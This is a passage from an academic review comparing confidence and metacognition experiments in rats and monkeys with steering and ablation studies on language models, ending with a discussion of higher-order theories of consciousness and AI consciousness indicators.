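The gap can shrink without confidence separating right answers from wrong ones any better. A model that is right on 20% of questions and always states 20% confidence has no gap, but its type-2 AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score, the average squared error of its stated confidence, is 0.16. Llama's Brier score after the ablation was 0.161, so if it answered about a fifth of the questions correctly, the ablation may have removed its metacognitive sensitivity along with its overconfidence.

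In both studies, the answer was already in the text when the intervention began, so its accuracy could not change. But muscimol was active in the rats' brains while they chose as well as while they waited. Miao and Ungar (2026) came closer to that situation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They first steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models only rated their chance of solving a problem. Varying the steering strength moved Mistral 7B's average rating on maths problems between 23% and 99%.

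When the models had to give a rating and solve the problem in the same response, stronger steering of confidence also made their solutions less accurate. The rats' choices, by contrast, stayed accurate when their confidence was altered. The difference may be partly due to task order, because the models gave their rating first and then solved the problem with the altered rating in their context. Information about accuracy and stated confidence was otherwise well separated in the models, as the feature directions that best predicted each were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

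When the answer is itself an expression of uncertainty, no intervention could remove the uncertainty and leave the answer intact. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes prompts that called for a statement of possibility. Zeroing 20 features associated with possibility made the model assert things as fact, and its score on these prompts fell from 99% to 0%. Zeroing 20 features associated with certainty had no effect on prompts that called for certainty, which suggests that certainty is the model's default and is spread more widely through the network.

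### Changing whether a model answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, which is a language model's version of opting out. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The table shows the results at the two extremes of steering.

| | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
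|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |

Steering towards high confidence could lower accuracy without making the model worse at the task, by leading it to answer harder questions. Between the two extremes, the model answered an additional 59.5% of the questions and gained 30.1 percentage points of correct answers. If steering did not change which answer it preferred, its accuracy on the additional questions was about 51%. When steered towards low confidence, the model would then have been declining questions on which it was somewhat less accurate than on those it answered, as a monkey with lower confidence or a stricter cut-off would.

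The result resembles that of the pulvinar experiment and has the same weakness. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing trials according to the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Adding that direction could make the model abstain less without changing its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

They tried to separate these effects statistically and attributed 67% of the change to confidence and 26% to the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of confidence again included the probability of abstaining, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable, so the measure and the behaviour overlap by definition.

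*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3-4B along directions associated with abstaining changed how often it abstained, while steering along random directions had no effect. Like the muscimol injections that missed the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, this control shows that disturbance alone is not enough to change the behavior. It does not show that the effective directions represent confidence.

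*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) based a task on the rat waiting experiment. A model answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no such difference.

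In Gemma 4 31B, a linear readout of the features just after the answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct. At that point the prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining. Kumaran then steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, probably because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The original answers could not change, since the model had given them before the steering began.

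Like the rat task, this design records a choice and a later commitment on the same trial. But a rat loses time by waiting, while the model gains and loses nothing by committing to an answer. The model's commitment is also a single yes-or-no decision, while a rat can wait for any length of time.

The experiment has one advantage over the rat task because it measures confidence separately from the behaviour that confidence is supposed to guide. In the rat task, waiting is both the measure and the behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot tell from waiting times alone whether a rat waits partly because it is ready to stay with its choice for reasons that have little to do with the chance of being right.

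## What the dissociations show about separate processes

In rats, monkeys and artificial networks, interventions have changed confidence behaviour but left accuracy about the same. The table compares the main cases. The "reverse pattern" would be an intervention that impaired choices and spared confidence.

| Disrupted component | Accuracy | Confidence | Reverse pattern | Best rival explanation |
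|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex, rats | No detectable change | Sensitivity fell, average wait unchanged | Not found | Changed expectations about the delays |
| Anterior cingulate cortex, rats | No significant change | Sensitivity fell, waits grew longer | Not found | Poorer control of waiting |
| Pulvinar, monkeys | No detectable change | More opting out, which resembles a change in bias | Not found | Less attention to one side, or less value placed on it |
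| Area 9 and supplementary eye field, monkeys | Memory not significantly changed | Sensitivity fell for a different kind of memory at each site | Only between kinds of bet | Loss of memory information that only the bet needs |
| Area 45a, monkeys | No significant change | Own chance of success influenced choices in reverse | Only between own success and outside odds | Trouble using motion as a cue to reward |
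| Self-model, simulated agents | 88.2% instead of 88.5% | Sensitivity fell to chance | Not found | The wiring guarantees the result |
| Uncertainty head, language model | Unchanged | Sensitivity falls to chance | Not found | The wiring guarantees the result |

None of these experiments showed impaired choice with intact confidence. The piriform injections that made rats worse at classifying odours also reached the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), and the studies that silenced the parietal area LIP did not measure confidence. The double dissociations in the prefrontal cortex are between two kinds of bet or two sources of reward, so they do not separate confidence from choice. The case for a separate confidence process therefore rests on single dissociations.

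### Fragile tasks

Neuropsychologists have long debated what dissociations show, mostly about patients with brain damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who pointed out that when temporal lobe damage impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch, both abilities might still depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more vulnerable to damage there. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Walking still depends on the knee, but running demands more of it.

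Confidence may be the more demanding task in the same way. To choose a port, a rat needs to know only which side of the boundary its reading falls on. With the noise of 10 percentage points used earlier, a reading of 60 gives a confidence of 0.84. If a disturbance lowered that reading to 52, the rat would still choose the same port, but its confidence would fall to 0.58. To decide how long to wait, the rat must also combine its confidence with what it knows about the delays and the value of its time. A mild disturbance could therefore disrupt the rat's waiting without changing its choice, even if both depended on the same tissue.

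This explanation works best for partial damage. If a drug completely silenced tissue that both tasks needed, performance on the easier task should drop too, unless another area took over. The rats' injections targeted only the lateral and ventrolateral OFC, so the rest of the OFC may have remained active.

Teuber thought that a double dissociation would solve the problem of vulnerability, but it does so only if the results cross in the right way. Davies describes an argument by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, which these invented scores illustrate:

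| Patient | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Severe damage | 30% | 50% |

One patient scores higher on Task I than on Task II, and the other shows the reverse. Damage to a single system could produce this apparent double dissociation if performance on Task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. Ruling out that explanation requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks, but here the patient with severe damage is worse at both.

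Shallice's point matters especially for confidence because accuracy and the type-2 AUROC have no common scale, so it makes little sense to say that a rat is better at choosing than at judging its choices. Researchers would need to compare two interventions and show that choices are better under one while metacognitive sensitivity is better under the other.

*What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003) reopened the debate in the journal *Cortex*. In a reply, Kadlec and van Rooij draw on Dunn and Kirsner's earlier work, which identified a stronger pattern called a reversed association. In this pattern, scores on two tasks rise or fall together across some conditions but move in opposite directions across others. Kadlec and van Rooij accept that a reversed association is sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes, though it does not show what those processes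 are.

### Double dissociations without matching modules

A double dissociation can easily suggest the wrong components, as computer models show. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, studied an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words much better than abstract ones, and at least one showed the opposite pattern. The network could reproduce both patterns, although no part of it was dedicated to either kind of word.

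Davies explains that one set of connections carried information forward from a word's spelling and produced a rough version of its meaning, which another set, running in a loop, refined. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the loop could support them more strongly. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the loop's connections did more harm to concrete words. The two sets of connections did different jobs, but neither job was specific to abstract or concrete words.

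Malharin and colleagues found both patterns after damage to just one set of connections. They trained ten simple networks to link the spelling of 80 words to their meanings, made ten copies of each and removed connections at random. After damage between spelling and meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the features of meaning produced only deficits for concrete words, so even these simple networks had become partly specialised.

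A researcher who picked two of the 100 networks as case studies could find a double dissociation that was due entirely to which connections were lost by chance. The animal results are less open to this objection than single-patient studies, because the effects were mostly consistent across individuals. In the OFC experiment, for example, sensitivity fell in all four rats.

Dissociations can mislead even when a system does have separate parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip of an early video game console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game.

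By the usual reasoning, the chip would have a *Donkey Kong* transistor and a *Space Invaders* transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need and another does not. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the chip repeat a single operation. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and similarly concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules.

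Waiting for water involves several processes, including confidence and knowledge of the delays. Of these two, the OFC might supply only knowledge of the delays.

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not prove that separate modules exist, but argues that neuropsychologists never needed such proof. He says they infer the best explanation of their data, as other scientists do, and a dissociation can favor one theory over another without settling the matter. For example, the leading theory in the 1960s was that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied a patient, KF, who could repeat back hardly more than one digit but learned new material normally. According to the theory, no such patient could exist, so the case counted heavily against it.

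This is a good reply, and it makes the inference depend on which rival theories are available. KF's case was strong evidence because the rival theory ruled it out. The rats' results would be equally strong evidence against a theory on which anything that disturbs confidence must also disturb choice. But a theory can hold that confidence and choice come from the same evidence without implying that.

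### One signal and two noisy readouts

Suppose the brain has a single evidence signal, *x*, on each trial. When the correct answer is "right", *x* follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The animal goes right if *x* is positive and left if it is negative, so it is correct on 84% of trials. Its confidence is the absolute value of *x*.

To find the type-2 AUROC, take one correct trial, where *x* is positive, and one error, where *x* is negative. The correct trial has the higher confidence whenever the two values add up to more than zero. Working out how often this happens gives:

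AUROC = 1 − [Φ(−√2) − Φ(−1)²] / [2Φ(1)Φ(−1)] = 0.80

As before, Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z* standard deviations.

Now suppose that noise enters as the brain converts *x* into confidence, so that the animal acts on |*x*| plus a random error. Guggenmos and Wyart (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, developed a model of this kind for human confidence ratings. The noise cannot affect the choice because it enters on the path to confidence. The table also shows what happens if the noise enters elsewhere.

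| Where extra noise enters | Standard deviation of extra noise | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 84% | 0.80 |
| Confidence readout | 0.5 | 84% | 0.74 |
| Confidence readout | 1 | 84% | 0.67 |
| Confidence readout | 2 | 84% | 0.60 |
| Confidence readout | 5 | 84% | 0.54 |
| Evidence itself | 1.7 | 69% | 0.66 |
| Choice readout | 1 | 76% | 0.88 |

As the readout noise grows, the AUROC approaches 0.5 and accuracy stays at 84%. The rats show this pattern, which requires no second body of evidence. Adding enough noise to *x* itself to double its total standard deviation to 2 lowers the AUROC about as much as readout noise of 1 does, but also reduces accuracy by 15 percentage points.

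In the last row, noise disturbs the conversion of *x* into a choice, so the animal sometimes goes left when *x* favours right. Confidence here means how strongly *x* supports the choice made, so it is negative after such a slip. Accuracy falls, but sensitivity rises because slips are easy to recognise. Together, the two kinds of readout noise produce a double dissociation that crosses in the way Shallice requires. Adding noise in the evidence as a further condition also produces a reversed association. It would be correct to infer two processes, but both would be readouts of one signal.

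The parietal recordings and the lesion results are compatible. Neurons in LIP can carry information about both choice and confidence because both come from the same evidence. Silencing an area on the pathway from that evidence to the animal's waiting or betting can still impair confidence without impairing the choice. The decoding results in monkeys fit this account, since the best weights for decoding the choice differed from those for decoding its accuracy.

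*Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system* (Wei and Wang, 2015) shows that one circuit can both choose a direction and opt out. Wei and Wang simulated 2,560 neurons that compete to represent a direction of motion, using an earlier model built to explain choices, not confidence. When they added an input for the sure target, the network opted out much as Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys did. It opted out when the two groups of neurons representing the directions fired at similar rates, and it needed no separate module to compare those rates.

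In this network, the strength of the sure target's input represents the size of its reward. A stronger input should make the network opt out more often, but could not affect its accuracy on trials without a sure target. Pulvinar silencing could therefore have affected opting out by changing how the sure option competes.

Guggenmos and Wyart also include biases in their model. Subtracting a constant from the readout mainly changes the bias, as shortening every wait does. Weakening the signal by a constant proportion also lowers sensitivity if noise enters afterwards. With readout noise of 1, halving |*x*| has the same effect on the ranking of trials as doubling the noise, so the AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.60. A drug that only weakened a confidence signal could therefore change both bias and sensitivity.

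Noise can affect confidence when the brain reads out the evidence or when the animal reports its confidence. If a rat reports confidence by how long it waits, an imprecise sense of time would add noise to the report. Both kinds of noise lower metacognitive sensitivity without reducing decision accuracy, so the rat experiment cannot distinguish between them.

### Confidence from the same evidence, later evidence or a second sample

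Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* compares three accounts of how the evidence behind a choice (*X*act) relates to the evidence behind confidence (*X*conf).

In the first-order model, *X*act and *X*conf are identical, as in the noise-free version of the example. In the post-decisional model, the brain keeps gathering evidence after the choice, so *X*conf is *X*act plus the new evidence. In the second-order model, *X*act and *X*conf are separate samples, each with its own noise, and they may be strongly or weakly correlated. The subject then uses *X*conf and the choice itself to estimate how likely the choice is to be right, much as it might judge another individual's answer.

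The choice gives information about *X*act that *X*conf may lack. If *X*conf is exactly zero, it favours neither answer, and a first-order subject would have a confidence of 0.5. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, a second-order subject has a confidence of about 0.7 in this case, because it knows that its choices are usually right.

| Prediction | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
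|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence can fall below 0.5, so the subject detects its own errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making a choice changes confidence, without any new evidence | No | No | Yes |
| Confidence can reflect better evidence than the choice did | No | Yes | Yes |

The noisy readout is a hierarchical model, in which confidence comes from a further, degraded representation of the evidence behind the choice. Fleming and Daw treat this as a special case of the second-order model, in which the samples are highly correlated and *X*conf is noisier. If the correlation is low, the model behaves more like two parallel streams of evidence. The model that Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch favour is parallel only in time, because it uses the same pair of accumulators for choice and confidence.

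Fleming and Daw think that the pulvinar and OFC results may fit a distinct confidence variable. They also show that in the second-order model, sensitivity can fall while accuracy stays the same, either because *X*conf becomes noisier or because it becomes more closely tied to *X*act. A subject whose confidence relies on the same faulty sample as its choice has no independent way to notice a mistake.

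The size of the loss helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the animal in the example receives a second sample, as good as the first, after it has chosen. Its accuracy stays at 84%, but its type-2 AUROC rises to 0.95. Blocking the late sample would bring the AUROC back to 0.80, still far above chance. A first-order subject would also have an AUROC of 0.80 if *X*conf were completely tied to *X*act. In the rats, the difference in accuracy between long and short waits almost vanished. A very noisy or disconnected readout would explain so large a loss, but losing late or independent evidence would not by itself.

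### Experiments that could separate the models

Most of the evidence that distinguishes these models comes from people. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports that signals of accumulating evidence continue after people commit to a choice, which helps them judge whether they were right. In *Pre- and post-decision signals of certainty in changing minds*, Barttfeld, Comay and colleagues (2025) discuss Goueytes and colleagues' recordings from inside the human brain. Signals before the decision appeared in the pre-supplementary motor area, near the midline of the frontal lobe, and signals after it appeared in the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex.

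Confidence in people may therefore depend on late evidence, to a degree that could vary with the task. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's monkeys reported the choice and the bet with one eye movement, which left no time for evidence between the two, whereas rats wait for seconds after choosing a port. *Contrasting Probabilistic and Intentional Accounts of Confidence in Perceptual Decisions* notes that the usual procedure, a decision followed by a confidence report, has itself motivated hierarchical models.

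Letting animals revise their choices would test for error detection. Under a first-order model without readout noise, a rat would always think its choice more likely right than wrong, so it should never switch ports, even if switching carried no penalty. Waiting times offer a rougher test. With the values used earlier for the best time to leave, a rat with a confidence of 0.5 should wait about 2.1 seconds, and one with a confidence of 0.2 should leave at once. Frequent departures well before 2.1 seconds would suggest the rat had noticed an error, although impatience or poor timing could also cause them.

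Researchers can test whether the choice itself informs confidence by asking for confidence before the choice on some trials and after it on others. Fleming and Daw discuss an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence separated correct answers from errors better when people gave it after deciding, as the second-order model predicts. Confidence given after the decision was also lower overall, as the model predicts, but the difference was not significant. Evidence gained after the decision might also explain the better separation, so experimenters have to control the time available in both conditions.

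Fleming and colleagues tested the role of action more directly by applying brief magnetic pulses to people's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Pulses that conflicted with the person's response lowered confidence on correct trials, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, but accuracy stayed the same. A model in which confidence depends only on sensory evidence does not predict these results.

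The result is also a reason for caution in comparing the animal studies. If the choice itself contributes to confidence, opting out measures something slightly different from waiting or betting after a choice, and silencing a brain area could affect one measure but not the other.

To find out when the OFC matters in rats, researchers could use light to silence it only after the animal has entered a port. Muscimol cannot show this because it acts throughout the trial. If silencing after the choice reduced sensitivity only to the level that the choice evidence alone could support, the rats would probably have lost late evidence. If sensitivity fell to chance, that would suggest that silencing had disrupted the readout or the control of waiting.

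Comparing, trial by trial, how long the rats wait with whether they later change their choice could also help locate the noise. Noise that enters before the pathways for these two behaviours split would distort both on the same trials, whereas noise in the control of waiting would distort only the waiting times.

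## Whether a separable confidence signal is a higher-order state

Even if experiments proved that rats have a distinct confidence process, its output might represent only the odour or the chance of water. The output would then not be a higher-order state, because it would represent nothing about the rat's own mind. Higher-order theories of consciousness give the most detailed accounts of higher-order states, which they use to explain why only some mental states are conscious.

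### What higher-order theories require

Seeing a red apple is a first-order state because it represents something in the world, while awareness that one is seeing the apple is a higher-order state because it represents the seeing. The philosopher David Rosenthal explains in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) that all higher-order theories rest on the "transitivity principle", which holds that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it.

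The awareness normally has to arise without conscious inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of someone who concludes from a session with a psychiatrist that they have an unconscious desire to kill their boss. They now know about the desire, but it may still not feel like a conscious one.

In Rosenthal's own theory, the awareness is a thought that one is in the state. This thought is rarely conscious, since that would take a further thought about it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that critics ask how an unconscious thought could make anything else conscious. Rosenthal distinguishes a state's being conscious from a person's being conscious *of* something. An unconscious thought can make a person aware of a perception, and on this theory that awareness is enough to make the perception conscious.

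A confidence estimate would not qualify as a thought of this kind. Rosenthal calls higher-order awareness "plainly different from metacognition", because people can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor states they are unaware of. For example, when someone stops thinking about a problem and the solution later comes to mind suddenly, Rosenthal infers that unconscious thinking led to the solution and that the person unconsciously monitored its steps. To meet Rosenthal's requirement, a rat would need something like the thought that it has judged the first odour to be stronger, not just a confidence value of 0.84 attached to the choice.

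Other versions are less demanding. Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, describe a relatively passive process that represents first-order states without deliberate introspection, and they note that some theorists doubt whether it needs concepts. But they say most proponents do not equate consciousness with metacognition or confidence. People are usually conscious of judging their confidence, whereas the processes behind inner awareness are usually unconscious. Brown and colleagues suggest that metacognition may have evolved first, for other purposes, and that evolution later reused its mechanism for consciousness. If so, an animal could have the confidence mechanism without using it for consciousness.

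Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory comes closest to counting confidence as the relevant state. Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that sensory neurons fire for many reasons besides a stimulus. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire at random, and visual areas carry information about objects that a person is only remembering or expecting. Lau proposes that a mechanism called the discriminator determines whether a signal reflects the world at that moment. It probably compares the signal with the usual level of noise and uses other cues, such as whether the signal changes with the person's intentions.

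The discriminator's output combines an assessment of reliability with a pointer, which in computing is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output means roughly that the signal at 101 reflects the world right now. The system that forms beliefs receives this output, and the person then tends to believe that there is a red dot, even after learning that there isn't one.

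This output is higher-order because it refers to one of the system's own sensory states. It resembles a confidence estimate, but the two can differ, as these invented trials from the odour task show:

| What the rat has to go on | Reliability of the odour signal | Confidence in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A strong smell, with a reading far from the boundary | High | 0.98 |
| A strong smell, with a reading exactly on the boundary | High | 0.50 |
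| No smell, but the left port is correct on 90% of trials | None | 0.90 |

Morales and Lau, in *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, give a visual version of the last case. Someone who knows that 70% of the stimuli are of type A can answer "A" with some confidence even with closed eyes. Lau's theory requires a higher-order state to estimate whether a *sensory signal* is reliable and to influence belief, so an estimate of whether a *choice* is right does not qualify by itself.

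Michel speculates that the brain might reuse some of the discriminator's computations for confidence ratings. Confidence would then be evidence that a discriminator exists. This predicts that people judge their accuracy poorly when they perceive something unconsciously, and Michel cites blindsight patients who could not bet accurately on stimuli in their blind field. But such bets are weak evidence because they also depend on the payoffs, as GY's did.

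### The argument from ablation

Researchers who build artificial systems often treat confidence as a sign of higher-order processing. Phua, in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), uses the type-2 AUROC as the indicator for higher-order theories and describes the self-model ablation as a way to separate "doing" from "knowing". *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) lists the paired networks of Pasquali and colleagues among the models based on higher-order thought theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that building AI systems that can audit their own internal states amounts to building a higher-order thought mechanism.

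An argument from ablation to a higher-order state needs three premises:

1. The confidence signal is separable, because removing it disturbs confidence but leaves choices as accurate as before.
2. The signal represents the system's own decision.
3. A representation of the system's own decision is a higher-order state of the kind that the theories require.

Separability has the most experimental support, although a noisy readout of shared evidence could produce the same results in animals, and the wiring guarantees them in Phua's agents. But separability is nearly irrelevant to whether a state is higher-order. If a drug disrupted only a rat's sense of time, the rat would wait for the wrong lengths of time but choose as accurately as before, yet a sense of time is not a representation of the rat's own mind. A higher-order state might also be impossible to remove separately if, as some philosophers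 hold, higher-order awareness is part of the state it makes one aware of.

The claim that the signal represents the rat's own decision is harder to establish. The philosopher Peter Carruthers treats animal uncertainty as a first-order attitude to the world or to risk. On this view, a rat leaves the port early because it only weakly expects water, which makes waiting longer a poor gamble, and not because it judges its decision to be doubtful. The folded X pattern in orbitofrontal neurons is compatible with this view, because a reading close to the boundary should produce a weak expectation whether or not the rat represents the reading as its own. The finding by Masset, Ott and colleagues that the same neurons track confidence for smells and sounds is also compatible with it, since a rat can expect water after either.

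In the usual task, the two interpretations predict the same value, because once the rat has chosen a port, the probability that water will come there is the probability that its choice was correct, except on catch trials. Experimenters could separate the two by sometimes opening only one port after the rat has sniffed the mixture. Suppose the rat judges from the odor that the right-hand port has a 0.84 probability of being correct, but only the left-hand port opens. A neuron that represents expected water should signal 0.16. A neuron that represents the rat's confidence in its own decision should still signal 0.84 if the rat had already settled on the right-hand port, or nothing if the rat had not yet decided.

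Another objection is that rats probably lack concepts such as "decision" or "judgement", and so cannot represent their decisions. The philosophers Joëlle Proust and Nicholas Shea both allow metacognition without concepts of mental states. For Proust, an animal can assess its own cognitive activity through feelings such as uncertainty, without representing that activity *as* mental. This makes metacognition in rats more plausible, but it need not involve a higher-order state. Shea's view leaves more room for such a state, because it allows a signal, such as the discriminator's pointer, to represent another internal state without concepts. Neither view answers Carruthers's objection, which is about what the rat's signal represents, not which concepts the rat has.

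Even if the signal did represent the rat's decision, it might be the wrong kind of representation. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought that one is in a state, and Lau's requires a judgement about a sensory signal. Also, by the transitivity principle, a suitable representation of the decision would make the decision conscious, but it would not make the rat's perception of the odour conscious, which is what most theories of conscious perception try to explain.

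### The indicator lists

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that neuroscientific theories associate with consciousness and that researchers could look for in AI systems. *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* summarises the approach as holding that a system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious. *The New AI Consciousness Paper* calls a related 2025 paper, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, "seminal".

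HOT-2 is the condition of "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". A second network could do this monitoring by reading a layer of the first and outputting the probability that the layer's representation is accurate. An uncertainty head has almost this design, but it learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a different task. If a language model's training data often repeated a false claim, the model may represent that claim with little noise, yet a good head should still give the resulting answer a low score. It is also debatable whether a model that receives only text has perceptual representations. A typical head therefore fits HOT-2 in its architecture, but it is unclear whether it does the monitoring that HOT-2 describes.

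HOT-3 is more demanding because it requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, and a "strong disposition to update beliefs" in line with the results of metacognitive monitoring. A head that nothing else in the model uses cannot meet this condition. Removing the head leaves every answer unchanged for the same reason, so the ablation is evidence that the model does not satisfy HOT-3, even though it seems to support a higher-order reading.

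The language model itself may come closer to meeting HOT-3. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested models for HOT-3 by giving them questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. The paper defined a belief as an internal representation that guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true.

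To measure a belief's strength, they copied the model's features into a separate run in which it had to describe an unnamed "x", then checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. They repeated this for every layer and reasoning step. If 45% of the copied features produced "Paris" and 20% produced "New York", Paris's dominance would be 0.25 higher.

In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when there was no hint. It shifted to 0.22 in favour of the false answer when the prompt attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to 0.40 when the prompt attributed it to Encyclopaedia Britannica. Amplifying a belief steered the final answer towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases across the models and tasks.

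The researchers then showed models examples labelled with the models' own belief dominance and asked them to predict it for new cases. The models' predictions were often well above chance, and they shifted when the researchers amplified a belief. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than an ablation, because the researchers changed an internal state and observed a change in the model's report about it. But a stronger representation of Paris might simply make Paris score higher as an answer, and the model could base its prediction on that without representing its own state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their evidence for metacognitive monitoring "supportive" and do not claim to have tested for consciousness.

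### Stronger tests than ablation

A signal about a system's own decision should differ between correct and wrong choices even when the stimulus is the same. The firing of orbitofrontal neurons in rats meets a version of this test, since it differed between correct and wrong choices about the same odour mixture before the outcome was revealed. However, no two sniffs deliver the same molecules to the nose, so some of the difference could come from the odour itself. Recorded sounds would allow a stricter test because experimenters could repeat them exactly, as Kiani and Shadlen did with moving dots.

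Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and let it choose its words partly at random. Suppose it answers correctly six times out of ten. A head like P(IK), which makes its prediction before the answer, gives the same estimate all ten times. Even if that estimate is a perfectly calibrated 0.6, its type-2 AUROC for this question is 0.5. A head that reads the features after each answer could score higher.

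Researchers could also run another model's answers through the same network. If the head scored them exactly as it scored the model's own answers, it would be assessing claims in general rather than its own model's decisions. Kadavath and colleagues found that heads were only slightly better at predicting which questions their own model could answer than which questions another model could.

Passing these tests would show that a signal depends on the system's internal state, but not that it *represents* that state, because a first-order expectation of water also varies with the rat's internal reading.

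Generalisation to new tasks would make it less likely that the system has learned a separate response to each stimulus. Orbitofrontal neurons respond to confidence about both smells and sounds, but the rats had practised with both. A more demanding experiment would train rats to wait for rewards after odour choices but reward them immediately for sorting sounds, then delay the sound rewards for the first time. If the rats waited longer after correct sound choices from the start, they could not have learned how long to wait for each sound, though they might still have learned how often each internal reading led to water.

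Uncertainty heads have so far generalised only partially to unfamiliar topics and tasks.

Confidence should also guide behaviour it was not trained to guide. The orbitofrontal signal does fairly well on this test, because it predicted both how long rats waited and how they changed their choices on later trials. The experimenters had designed the delays to reveal confidence, but they had not trained the rats to learn more from surprising rewards. However, an expectation of water could guide the same behaviour. An uncertainty head fails the test unless something else in the system uses its output. A developer could add a rule that withholds any answer with a score below 0.5, but then the developer, rather than the model, has decided how to use the score.

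The most informative test is whether the signal can misrepresent the system's own state. Rosenthal argues that human awareness sometimes misrepresents a person's own state. In change blindness, a person fails to notice a large change in an object and remains aware of seeing its old appearance, although the visual system has registered the new one.

Confidence can go wrong in a similar way if it depends on an outdated assumption about internal noise. If a rat's readings have noise of 10 percentage points and the mixture contains 56% of the first odour, the rat chooses correctly on 73% of trials and its confidence averages 0.78. If the noise doubles but the rat's brain still calculates confidence as if the noise were 10 points, accuracy falls to 62%. But confidence rises to 0.86, because the noisier readings lie further from the boundary on average.

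Michel describes an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues in which magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. Microstimulation had a similar but smaller effect on monkeys in a study by Fetsch and colleagues. According to Michel, the discriminator failed to adjust to the extra activity and so classified noise as a reliable signal.

A first-order account can explain the same results as mistakes about the stimulus. A person who treats noise as strong evidence might be wrong about how reliable their own vision is, or just about how clear the picture is. Samaha and Denison (2022) report a related effect without stimulating the brain. When the contrast of a striped pattern and the noise around it increased in proportion, people became more confident but no more accurate. To show that the error concerns the person's own state, researchers would need a case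 in which the person describes the stimulus correctly but misjudges how well they perceived it.

In rats, experimenters could activate the orbitofrontal neurons that normally fire when confidence is low. If the animals then left early after easy, correct choices, the signal would have caused a mistake. Combining this with the experiment in which only one port opens would help show whether the mistake was about the decision or the water.

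Misrepresentation is also hard to demonstrate in an uncertainty head, as the toy language model shows. On the second question, the model's features were 3 and −0.5, and the head estimated a 0.27 chance that the model's answer was right. If researchers raise the second feature to 1, the estimate rises to 0.88 and the answer stays the same. If that answer is wrong, the estimate is now far too high, but the head has read the model's features correctly. A closer parallel to the rat with doubled noise would arise if developers retrained the model but not the head, and the second feature no longer indicated accuracy. The head would then treat the model's internal signals as more reliable than they are.

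### From a higher-order representation to consciousness

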